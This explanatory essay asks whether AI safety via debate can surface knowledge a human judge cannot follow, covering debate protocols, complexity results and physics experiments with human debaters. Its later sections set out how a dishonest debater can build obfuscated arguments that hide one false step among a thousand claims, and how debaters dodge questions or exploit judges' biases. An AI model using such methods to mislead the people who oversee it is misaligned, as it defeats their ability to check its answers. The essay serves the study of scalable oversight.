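# Whether AI debate can surface knowledge a human judge cannot understand

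## How AI debate works and what the objection says

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a person reads the debate and picks a winner, and training reinforces the winner's behaviour. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker supervisor can steer a stronger system.

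Debate is meant to address a gap in ordinary training. People can train a system on some tasks by demonstrating them, as with labelling photographs. They can train it on others by grading its attempts, even if they can't do the task themselves, as with a backflip. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could be trained to point out those flaws, but its criticisms might also be flawed, as might any criticisms of them. Debate lets this exchange continue until a person can decide. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues similarly argue in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that people may struggle to judge systems that match or exceed them on a wide range of tasks, and that another system of that strength can act as the critic.

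### The rules, and the hope behind them

The simplest version of the game has five rules.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may state the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge, a person who knows less than the debaters, reads the exchange and names a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

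The judge also needs instructions, and Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding the debater who said "the most useful true thing".

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines each debater's expected payoff as its probability of winning. Let $V$ be the judge's procedure, $x$ the question, and $a$ and $b$ the two debaters' strategies, with $V = 1$ when the first debater wins. The first debater's expected payoff is $P[V(x,a,b)=1]$, and the second's is $1 - P[V(x,a,b)=1]$. The formula has no separate term for truth, so truth can affect the payoff only through $V$.

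The debaters train by self-play, as AlphaZero did when it reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself. A single network can play both sides, so neither debater outclasses the other. After training, users can ask a question and take the answer from the second step without running a debate. Beth Barnes, who ran experiments on debate, described the aim on the podcast AXRP (2021) as producing a model that gives correct answers by training it to win debates.

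Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not thought of, so the judge now favours Alaska. Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing more to say, Bob wins.

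The judge changed sides twice here, and stopping after the passport objection would have given the wrong result. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The debaters covered little of the subject. They did not compare beaches or flight times, and Alice could not switch to Hawaii partway through without conceding that Alaska had lost. All the relevant points and counterpoints form an argument tree, in which a claim is split into subclaims, and those into further subclaims, down to claims the judge can settle directly. One debate follows one path through the tree. If Alice is a strong debater, she will have picked her most damaging objection to Bali, so its failure is evidence that her other objections would have failed too.

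This case is easy because the judge knows what a passport is and can tell whether two weeks is soon enough. The judge lacked only a relevant fact, and the debater who stood to gain from that fact supplied it.

"AI Safety via Debate" expresses the general hope that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything else the judge can check, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. If that holds, the game should settle into a state in which both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because any lie would lose. The rules don't require either side to lie, but it is useful to call the debater who defends the answer both believe correct the honest debater, and its opponent the dishonest debater, because the scheme depends on which of them wins when they disagree.

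Irving and colleagues treat the hope for debate as an empirical question whose answer depends heavily on the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier. It helps a judge who can follow good arguments reach answers the judge couldn't have worked out alone, but it gives a judge who welcomes flattering falsehoods more persuasive ones. Recent training results are mixed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weaker model judged stronger language models, and debate training made the stronger models game the judge less. But convincing the judge of a correct solution after the opponent had offered a flawed derivation appeared considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots.

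### The objection

The objection is meant to hold even if the debaters are skilled and the judge is attentive and fair. Training strengthens what is rewarded. The reward depends only on the verdict, and the verdict depends on what the judge can assess. If a debater knows something that cannot be put in a form the judge can assess, that knowledge is not rewarded, so training does not tend to bring it out.

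Debate can not only fail to surface such knowledge but also train an AI to give false answers. Suppose the true answer rests on knowledge the judge cannot understand, while a false answer has a plausible case that nobody can refute in the judge's terms. The honest debater then loses. Since both debaters are copies of one network, the network learns to give the false answer even though it had the true one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proves that the debater arguing for the correct answer can always expect the larger payoff, but only where a suitable debate protocol for the question exists. The objection is that no such protocol exists for much of what an AI knows.

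Debate can reward knowledge that an AI cannot explain. A strong Go program cannot tell a novice why a move is good, but Irving and colleagues note that if two copies of the program play the game to its end, even a novice can see which side has the higher score. The program's intuitive knowledge of the board is fully rewarded because it has consequences that the judge can count. The objection therefore applies only to knowledge that has no such consequences within the length of a debate. This is a narrower category than "intuition", but probably still a large one, since few questions outside games end with a score.

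Under the 2018 proposal, the judge should also reward a debater who admits ignorance on a hard question and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. This helps when nobody knows the answer, but not when a debater knows it and can't explain it to the judge. An honest debater could only say "Bali, but I can't show you why", and a dishonest one can say the same about Alaska, so the judge can do no better than leave the question open. Irving and colleagues regard honest ignorance as acceptable and successful lies as potentially disastrous. They add that people may not want answers nobody can explain, since systems that give them may be less trustworthy. This is a reasonable defence of debate as a safety measure, but it means accepting that debate will not surface some of what a debater knows.

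The 2018 paper itself raises the objection that sophisticated arguments will depend on concepts the judge cannot understand, and that people routinely reason with concepts they cannot formalise. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano later tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. Their stated goal was a mechanism for learning anything that a machine learning model knows. They concluded in *Debate update* that experts are justified in being 90% confident of far more answers than they could defend, in a reasonable time, with an argument whose every step a layperson could verify. If this gap exists between a physicist and a layperson, it is probably no smaller between a person and a much more capable AI.

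Formal work on debate has mostly set this gap aside. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that the literature generally assumes some exchange of arguments could certify the answer to the question being debated, and that the complexity results about how much a limited judge can decide all start from this assumption. The paper proposes to remedy this by making learning central to the subject.

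### Three ways knowledge can lie beyond the judge

"What the judge cannot assess" covers several quite different situations, and debate does not fare equally well in all of them.

Sometimes an argument is too long to read, even though each part is easy to understand. For example, a shopkeeper might say that her accounts for the past ten years are correct and offer a room full of receipts as evidence. Anyone could check a single receipt against the ledger, but nobody is going to check them all. In theory, debate suits this situation well, because an opponent who knows of a false entry can point to it.

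People sometimes know things without being able to give reasons for them. A woman answers the phone, hears one word and knows that it is her brother, and she is almost never wrong. Asked how she knows, she can say only that it sounds like him. Years of hearing his voice have taught her to recognise it, but she has no step-by-step argument that she could defend or a sceptic could attack. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowing things by reasoning step by step and knowing them by learning from data and generalising, and they place debate in the first category.

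Sometimes a debater has good reasons, but they depend on concepts the judge lacks. *The limits of AI safety via debate* gives the example of a time traveller who must convince someone from the year 1800 that he played the video game Fortnite earlier that day, while an equally well-informed opponent denies it. The traveller can explain at any length, but his explanation relies on computers and the internet, and his listener doesn't know what these are.

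The three problems can turn into one another. Barnes and Christiano observe that an expert's concepts keep an argument short, that the argument becomes far longer without them, and that the expert may trust those concepts because of experience rather than any proof. Spelling out a missing concept in simpler terms therefore replaces a problem of concepts with a problem of length. Debate was designed to solve the problem of length, so it matters a great deal whether a concept can always be spelled out this way and how much longer that makes the argument.

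A neural network's latent knowledge is the information it uses internally to make predictions, whether or not it reports that information. An ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to represent the world. For example, a person might think of a room as containing a table, while a model keeps track of atoms. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how people could train a model to report what it knows. Their example is an imaginary vault run by an AI, with cameras that a thief can fool. They conclude that debate, which Christiano had helped invent three years earlier, would not solve this problem even if every other difficulty with debate were overcome.

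### Understanding a claim and having grounds to accept it

A judge can sometimes rule on a claim without understanding why it is true. The word "understand" can blur the difference between several things. Understanding a claim means knowing what the world would be like if it were true. Understanding why it is true means grasping the reasons that make it so. Having good grounds for accepting it means having evidence that justifies believing it, and that evidence may have little to do with why it is true. The woman's husband knows what "that's your brother" means. Neither of them can explain how she recognized his brother from one word, but he has excellent grounds for believing her because she has almost always been right before.

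A judge can even have grounds for accepting a claim without understanding it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is a certain lemma on page 1729. Bob defends the lemma, and the dispute narrows to something like this: a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor; forgetful functors are unique; left adjoints are unique; so the free functor is unique. Alice accepts the first three statements and denies the fourth. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the fourth follows from the others, and gives Bob the win. Alice can't then claim that the first mistake is somewhere else, because she had to commit to its location at the start.

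The authors expect this example to leave readers uneasy, with good reason. People may be bad at checking inferences full of words they don't know, and a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. But the example shows that a judge who lacks the concepts is not automatically helpless. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a related point in reply to the Fortnite case. He said the listener from 1800 does not have to understand electricity, only to find the claim about it more plausible than the counterclaim. The essay's author largely came to agree. This is much easier for a judge to do, but the judge's sense of what is more plausible is good grounds for a decision only if plausibility tends to follow the truth, which was the original hope.

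Debate is meant to give the judge grounds for believing an answer, rather than an understanding of it. OpenAI's 2018 announcement, *AI safety via debate*, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses, and jurors do not become experts by hearing a case. So the objection has to show that the judge lacks adequate grounds, not just understanding. Those grounds come only partly from the transcript. As Barnes said on AXRP, a won debate is evidence for the winning answer only if the opponent played reasonably and raised all the relevant criticisms. The judge is therefore relying on a critic's silence, which is weak evidence if the critic had a decisive objection that it could not put into words.

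Human judges also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as a fallible checker, so its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a different problem, in which a debater can frame truthful evidence so that the judge verifies the right proposition but still comes away with the interpretation that suits the debater.

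## How a judge can rule on an argument too large to read

An argument tree can be far too large for anyone to read, but a debate follows only one path through it. If every claim splits into two subclaims for 20 levels, the bottom level has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, claims. Reading them at one a minute would take about two years without a break. The debaters start at the top claim and move to one subclaim at each level, so they visit 20 subclaims, and the judge has to settle only the last.

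Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a prime-counting problem that fits a tree of this size. There are 82,025 primes below 1,048,576. Suppose Alice says there are 82,026, and Bob says she is wrong.

1. Alice splits the range in half and gives a count for each half. The true counts are 43,390 for the lower half and 38,635 for the upper. Her two counts have to add up to her total, so at least one of them must be wrong. Say she claims 38,636 for the upper half.
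2. Bob points to the upper half. Alice splits it again and gives two new counts, and again at least one is wrong.
3. They go on until the range has shrunk to a single number. After 20 splits, Alice might be defending the claim that 1,048,575 is prime.

That number ends in 5, so the judge can see that it isn't prime, and Bob wins. The judge has done 20 additions and looked at one number. If Alice had started with the right total, she could have given the right counts at every step, and Bob would have had no false count to point to.

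Some long arguments are more like a chain than a tree, because each step depends on the one before. Irving and colleagues turn the chain into a tree by having Alice state where the argument stands at its midpoint. Bob then says which half contains the mistake, Alice states where the argument stands at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat this until one step is left. For a chain of a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds.

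The same method helps when the question or answer is too large to show in full. If the debaters disagree about a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky, or a hundred-page summary of an economic policy, each can show the judge the small part that matters. Irving and colleagues add that the part shown must be genuine. For example, two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody uncovers it.

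### Why the last claim is informative

On its own, the fact that 1,048,575 isn't prime is almost no evidence of how many primes there are. It matters because Alice had to defend a total, and Bob, who wanted her to lose, chose which part of it to challenge. If he had known where her count was wrong, he would have challenged it there. So if the debate ends on a claim that turns out to be true, Bob probably had no false one to challenge.

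As in the holiday debate, the judge treats the path as the strongest attack available. This is safe only under optimal play, in which neither debater misses its best move. If Bob guessed which half to pick, and Alice had miscounted at only one number, he would find that number about once in a million debates. In the rest, the judge would see a short exchange ending in a true claim about one number. The verdict would be wrong, and that claim would not reveal the error. Debate spares the judge from searching the tree by relying on an opponent who already knows where to search. The next section covers arguments for which no such opponent exists.

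### What the complexity results cover

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they take to solve, gives a way to measure this method's reach. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They ask which problems $H$ can help to solve under different arrangements.

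If the judge $H$ answers the question $q$ alone, it can handle the class called P. If an AI system proposes an answer $x$ and $H$ only checks it, the class grows to NP, which contains problems whose solutions are easy to check even if they are hard to find, such as a large sudoku. The answer to $q$ is then yes when $\exists x.\,H(q,x)$, meaning there is some $x$ that $H$ accepts.

Adding an opponent changes the formula to $\exists x\,\forall y.\,H(q,x,y)$, which means there is some $x$ that $H$ accepts whatever objection $y$ the opponent raises. In the holiday example, $x$ would be a destination that survives every objection. Further turns add further pairs of symbols. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect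 play in a turn-limited game of Go, and the simulation of a physical process for an exponential number of steps, as long as the description of the process at any one moment stays reasonably short. Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal debate gives the right answer.

Barnes and Christiano later added cross-examination, in which a debater can ask its opponent a series of questions and the opponent has to answer each without seeing its answers to the others. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* recounts that this extends debate to NEXP, a class that contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. A liar who could remember its earlier answers might adjust its story to fit them. Without them, it has to commit to one enormous story from the start, and the judge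 needs to see only the small part where the story fails.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power who always find the best move. Irving and colleagues call them "analogies only" and don't expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE. In response to the objection, I think the results show at most that size alone doesn't put an argument beyond a judge's reach. They don't cover a judge who can't understand the final statement, because they assume that $H$, a program, always judges it correctly.

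### Treating human judgement as a black box

A guarantee that an honest debater can win is not much help if the debater would have to compute for longer than the age of the universe. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* addresses this by limiting the work for both the honest debater and the human judge. The honest debater needs to do only slightly more work than it would take to solve the problem, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed, however long the solution is.

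*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the simplest version of the protocol:

1. Alice writes out every step of her solution. Wherever the task calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, putting at most one question to a person. If the step is right, Alice wins. If it isn't, Bob wins.

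For example, a researcher might want a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, with instructions to leave out studies that have clear methodological flaws. Only human judgement can settle which flaws are "clear". Alice may have to decide this hundreds of times, but a person has to rule on only the decision that Bob disputes.

The proofs model human judgement as an oracle. In complexity theory, an oracle answers each question in one step, but nobody can see how it reaches the answer. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they have learned about people, so only the judge's questions count as using human time. Because people don't always give the same answer, a fuller version of the protocol has Alice predict the probability of a "yes" and lets Bob challenge it.

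The oracle also explains why the scheme needs two AI systems. A single untrusted system, with no opponent, can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but the proof of this theorem rewrites the problem as equations and tests them at random numerical values. A person can judge whether a clause in a contract is fair, but can't judge most of those values because they don't correspond to any clause. The theorem fails once the problem involves a black box, whereas the PSPACE result for debate still holds, because its proof only has the two players take turns filling in the $x$ and the $y$.

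Complexity theorists say that a result "relativises" if it still holds when everyone involved has access to the same black box. In 2025, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute argued that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for ways to meet this requirement without an opposing debater. They object that debate needs two equally able systems and an incentive for one of them to be truthful, and that both conditions may be unrealistic.

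Their alternative works if the task is robust, meaning the final answer stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it are wrong. A checker can then test a random sample of those judgements, since a false answer would need many false ones to support it. This seems reasonable for a literature review but much less so for a legal contract, although Chen and colleagues use contracts as an example. The paper on doubly-efficient debate points out that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A random sample would probably miss a misplaced comma, while an opponent who had read the whole contract could point to it.

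The doubly-efficient result applies only if the debaters can write out their reasoning in a form that people, given enough time and care, could check in full. The theorem shows that a debate can then settle the question with a few judgements.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives an argument that every computation could be put into steps that people can judge. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a standard conjecture about computers, a simple universal machine can carry out any computation with only a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI's work are both computations, so the human version of that work should be at most polynomially longer. But as the essay notes, "polynomially longer" may still be hopelessly long. For example, a model may have learned a shortcut from its training data that takes a few steps, while the human version takes as many steps as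 there are items in the data.

The argument also doesn't establish that a neural network's answer is right, which is what the judge wants to know. A person with a pencil and unlimited time could confirm every multiplication in the network, but that would show only that the network's answer is "yes".

To deal with the problem of length, the essay adds a second oracle for the AI's own learned shortcuts. This oracle can answer questions that the human one can't, and each answer is assigned a length, which is the number of human-judgeable steps it would take to spell it out. The hope is that a debate could use the short AI version to locate the part under dispute and spell out only that part. When the debaters have limited power, the obvious ways of doing this fail, for reasons given in the next section.

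### How few judgements are enough

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of the question and the transcript a judge has to read. They find that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. If there are a million steps, Bob's message to the judge takes about 20 bits, because 20 bits are enough to number a million things. The judge then reads three more bits: Alice's result for that step and the two values that went into it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. The number of bits the judge reads rises slowly with the size of the computation, so a trillion steps would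 take about 43.

These are bits rather than human judgements, and the proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the count would change if the judge also had to consult people about their values.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, drop the assumption of unlimited power and consider arguments in which the evidence is a matter of degree. Suppose people would accept a claim if most of the sound papers in a field supported it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If she is lying about the claim, fewer than half support it, so she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from the two thirds she listed as supporting the claim, his chance of finding one she misdescribed is at least $\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$.

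Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. A single mistake would change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses. Li and colleagues defend this rule by saying that people should distrust an argument that depends on fuzzy judgements and would fail if any one of them were wrong. But some true claims depend on a single fact, and an honest Alice needs to find another way to argue for them.

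The approach extends to deeper trees. If $\rho$ measures how sensitive each split is (4 in the first example) and the tree has $d$ levels, Bob traces a lie to the bottom with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$ in each run. If each claim rests on 99 others and the tree has three levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. With $\rho$ still at 4, Bob succeeds in at least 1 of every 64 runs on average, so about 300 runs, with one human judgement in each, would catch Alice 99% of the time.

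Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better for this class of problems if it treats human judgement as a black box. They conclude that further progress will require dropping that assumption. Their conclusion is about efficiency, but it also bears on the objection, because a theory that treats the judge as a box that returns correct answers cannot represent someone who doesn't understand the question.

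### Whether the judge has to know the concepts

The case of the time traveller and the video game tests what happens when the judge lacks the concepts. Marius Hobbhahn, whose essay presents it, first thought that the traveller would have to convince his listener from 1800 that electricity, computers, video games and the internet all exist. Rohin Shah replied that the full explanation needs to exist only as a tree of claims, which might contain $2^{1000}$ of them, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The debate would follow one path through the tree and might end on a claim the listener can test, such as that two balloons rubbed on hair push each other away slightly.

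Hobbhahn still objected that the traveller has to show both that such a game is possible and that he actually played it, so an opponent who lost the argument about one could switch to the other. Shah answered that the rules give the opponent only one attempt, so the opponent should attack whichever part is weaker. The listener never finds out why the other part is true, but can infer that the opponent thought it would be harder to attack.

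Hobbhahn's essay also suggested that some concepts might be beyond people. Shah thought a person would probably grasp an AI's concept after studying it, and every step by which the AI arrived at it, for a billion years. If so, a suitable tree probably exists, and a debate might reach the same verdict in far less time. Hobbhahn asked in reply whether anyone could teach quantum physics to a dog. Shah thought a billion years might be enough even for that, but he agreed that dogs as they are now would make bad judges. They fall below a universality threshold, a level of general reasoning above which a mind can reach any concept given enough time. He accepted that if people also fall below the threshold, debate wouldn't help with ideas they could never reach.

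Hobbhahn conceded the principle but still expected practical trouble with ideas that take generations to explain. He also raised a case in which current physics is badly wrong and both debaters know it. The dishonest debater can argue from the textbook and sound sensible, while the honest one has to introduce an unfamiliar theory. Shah partly accepted this, agreeing that a short debate would reward the dishonest side. Hobbhahn came to think that a longer debate might not, because the honest debater could first point out where the textbook fails and then introduce the new theory gradually.

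I find Shah's reply convincing about size and less convincing about concepts. The judge ruling on the balloons is an ordinary person who hasn't had the billion years of study. That person can settle the claim at the bottom, but someone also has to check how it connects to the claims above. In the prime-counting debate, the judge checked at every level that the two halves added up to the whole. Without this check, a true claim at the bottom could be used to support anything. The traveller could show that balloons repel each other and present this as proof that he flew to the moon yesterday.

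Li and colleagues explicitly require that a person be able to verify easily that correct answers to the subclaims would give the correct answer to the claim they support. An opponent can dispute this connection, but must do so in words the judge can assess. If the connection is "machines that switch currents on and off can store a picture", the listener from 1800 may have no idea what would count for or against it.

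A later reader of Hobbhahn's essay made a similar objection. Splitting a claim into "A and B" helps only if the judge knows what A and B mean, and a judge who doesn't may also be unable to appreciate a good refutation of either. The reader's example was schemes, the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry, which take a long time to explain to someone who hasn't learned the ideas the definition depends on.

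The same reader hoped that complicated concepts usually have what programmers call interfaces, a few properties that people can use without knowing what lies behind them. A debater might say only that a scheme has a certain property, and the judge might follow what that implies. The dispute about free functors worked this way, since the judge could see that a conclusion followed without knowing what a functor was. But an interface helps only while both sides agree that the property holds. If they don't, the debate has to go into the definition, and the explanation becomes long again. A tree can still handle the length if the definition eventually comes down to things the judge knows, which may not be true of a concept with no human counterpart.

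### Checking without understanding

A person can sometimes test an answer reliably without knowing how anyone arrived at it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, calls this "verifiability without transparency" and works out when it is possible. The setting is a single language model answering a person's questions rather than a debate. It is useful here because the person can make mistakes, whereas the debate theorems treat human judgements as the standard of correctness.

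The guarantee depends on two numbers for each round. One is $q$, the highest probability that a check would pass a false claim if the person carried it out correctly. The other is $c$, the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. Together they limit the chance that a false claim gets through a round:

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1-q).$$

Each passed check multiplies the evidence for the claim by $1/\bar{q}$, and a single failed check ends the review. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the error rate they will tolerate. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most $\delta$, however the model adapts its answers.

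A judge can check whether two large tables of numbers were multiplied correctly without redoing the multiplication, using a test that catches a wrong answer half the time. If the judge carries out the test correctly 99% of the time, then $\bar{q}$, the risk of accepting a false answer in one pass, is 0.505, and five passes reduce that risk to about 3%. A true answer gets through all five at least 95% of the time, provided the model always responds adequately. If the judge is right only 90% of the time, it takes six passes to bring the risk below 5%, and a true answer is guaranteed to get through all six at least 53% of the time. More passes make it less likely that a false answer is accepted, but they also give the judge more chances to reject a true one by mistake.

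The paper's main example shows how much checking a judge may have to do without an opponent. A model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists the requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once, and checks them at random, with repeats. If only one of 200 requirements fails, the organiser needs about 600 checks to reduce the risk of missing it to 5%, even if every check is accurate. Going through the whole list would be quicker. If an opponent had noticed the clash and pointed it out, the organiser would only have to compare the times of two sessions.

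The paper's experiments used a second language model in place of the person, with difficult questions from two test sets, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Answers that the checker accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. Because no people took part, the experiments can't show how large $c$ would be in practice. The organiser also has an advantage that many judges would lack, because everyone knows what it means for two sessions to overlap, even without knowing anything about scheduling algorithms.

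Buhl and colleagues' safety case for debate assumes a similar condition, that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions people actually have to judge. Occasional slips are fairly harmless, because the protocol can ask again or ask someone else. A mistake that most people would make is much more dangerous, because a dishonest debater who knows about it can build an argument that leads to it, even if such mistakes are rare across the whole tree. UK AISI describes systematic human error as a major problem for the correctness of debate, and lists as an open question whether a newer debate protocol could let one player block questions that exploit a shared human bias.

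## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Bob won the prime-counting debate because he knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so some step must be wrong, but neither can tell which one. Bob can only tell the judge that a mistake exists. The judge picks a step, checks it, and almost certainly finds nothing wrong.

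Irving and others warned that debate might fail if finding the best move took too much computation. Years later, in December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that people could often create this situation deliberately, using ordinary-language arguments that looked much like honest ones.

### The physics debates

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments that began at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. People who understood physics well stood in for powerful AI systems, and a layperson judged. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a large and obvious advantage, rather than one visible only in statistics.

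The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of the concepts. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read. They chose physics partly because debaters had to use concepts that were unfamiliar and confusing to the judge.

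Barnes and colleagues excluded a question about slinkies from their experiments. Videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could convincingly explain why. The experimenters did not expect debate to work when a debater has evidence but no explanation. Their experiments therefore left out much of what the objection is about, and debate still had problems on questions chosen to suit it.

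Many crowd workers recruited as judges were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the team began to screen them. A judge had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected careful thinkers who would still find the debate questions hard.

At first, dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the conversation away from their weak points. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate couldn't reliably pick the right side. The team then made debaters break their arguments into separate claims and pursue one at a time. Dishonest debaters responded by changing what they said a claim had meant, so the team added cross-examination to address this. After these changes, the remaining problem was obfuscated arguments.

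As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an argument whose flaw neither side could find for every physics question they were studying. They published argument trees for false answers to puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in any of these trees without looking at every claim. At the early splits, it was unclear which half of the argument contained the mistake.

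They also published parts of honest trees for comparison, and these did not look much better. Two of the trees had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument filled in. In another, about three icebergs, more than 20 claims reduced only one branch to something a judge could settle. The debaters' widest disagreement about the claims at the bottom was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

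These small differences matter because the doubts add up. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent claims, each 96% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 29%. At 99% each, it is 74%. A dishonest debater can therefore agree that every claim is almost certainly right and still say that the conclusion is probably wrong. Few laypeople could tell whether a claim about buoyancy is 96% or 99% likely to be true.

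Barnes and Christiano did not report how often obfuscated arguments fooled judges. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes answered that the team had not tested this systematically. The finding is the considered opinion of a few people who were trying to make debate work. It is good evidence that debaters can use obfuscated arguments, but we can infer little from it about how often trained AI systems would discover this strategy.

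### How to hide one error among a thousand claims

Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw neither debater can find. The dishonest debater picks a claim related to their answer that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough to help the dishonest debater's case if the judge accepts it. The dishonest debater argues that the claim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends each of those points in the same way.

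A version in formal logic shows why this works. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim $F$, that two plus two is five. There is a coin in a sealed box, and neither debater has seen it. Let $A$ be the claim that the coin shows heads. Alice makes two claims:

1. $A$: the coin shows heads.
2. $A \Rightarrow F$: if the coin shows heads, then two plus two is five.

If both were true, $F$ would follow. Since $F$ is false, exactly one of them must be false. The second is false if the coin shows heads, and the first is false if it shows tails. With tails, the second counts as true because logicians treat an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. Bob knows all this, but has only an even chance of challenging the false one.

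Alice can then split each claim again, using new coins. To defend $A$, she takes a claim $B$ about a second coin and asserts $B \Rightarrow A$ and $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$. If $A$ is true, both are true. If $A$ is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on the second coin. She can defend $A \Rightarrow F$ in the same way with a third coin, which gives four claims in total, one of them false.

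Each further level doubles the number of claims, but exactly one is still false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims. If Bob guesses at each split, he reaches the false one about once in 1,024 debates. In the rest, the judge opens the boxes, sees that the last claim is true, and rules that two plus two is five.

No sensible judge would accept this argument, because coins have nothing to do with arithmetic. In the physics debates, claims about forces and motion replaced the coins, and an honest debater might well have made the same claims.

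Barnes and Christiano's other example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be too hard to factor. Bob says it has prime factors besides itself. He can run a test that shows a number has factors without finding them, and can prove that the test works. Alice says it has none, and splits her case into two claims, that there is no prime factor below some number $X$ and that there is none above it. She picks $X$ so that both claims seem equally doubtful. At least one of them is false, but if Bob could reliably tell which one, he could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range.

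Alice can make the same complaint about Bob's proof, that it must contain a mistake she can't find. A judge who checks a step will always find it correct if it is from Bob's argument, and almost always if it is from Alice's.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in a real debate. Bob could explain that checking his proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. The judge could then count Alice's failure to find a mistake in the proof in Bob's favour, but would learn nothing from Bob's failure to find a factor. Judges could also refuse to hear any argument of this form. Barnes and Christiano worried more about the physics trees, where the two sides' arguments looked alike, and noted that people have believed incorrect proofs for years.

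### Why the expert's knowledge doesn't help

An expert can be certain that an argument is wrong and still not know where the error is. In the ice cube puzzle, Bob knows that a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water. Melting doesn't change that weight, and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing, so the level stays the same. Suppose Alice says it falls. She divides the surface of the cube into a billion tiny patches and gives the force of the water on each, with one figure wrong by enough to change the total. Bob knows the total must be wrong, but his principle is useful because it lets him ignore the patches, so he can't use it to find the wrong figure.

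Obfuscated arguments can arise here because the judge lacks Bob's understanding. A judge who shared Bob's concept could accept his short argument, and Alice's patches would not matter. Without that concept, the judge has to rely on the long version, which is unfamiliar to Bob too. He has never thought about the problem that way, so his expertise is little help in searching it for flaws.

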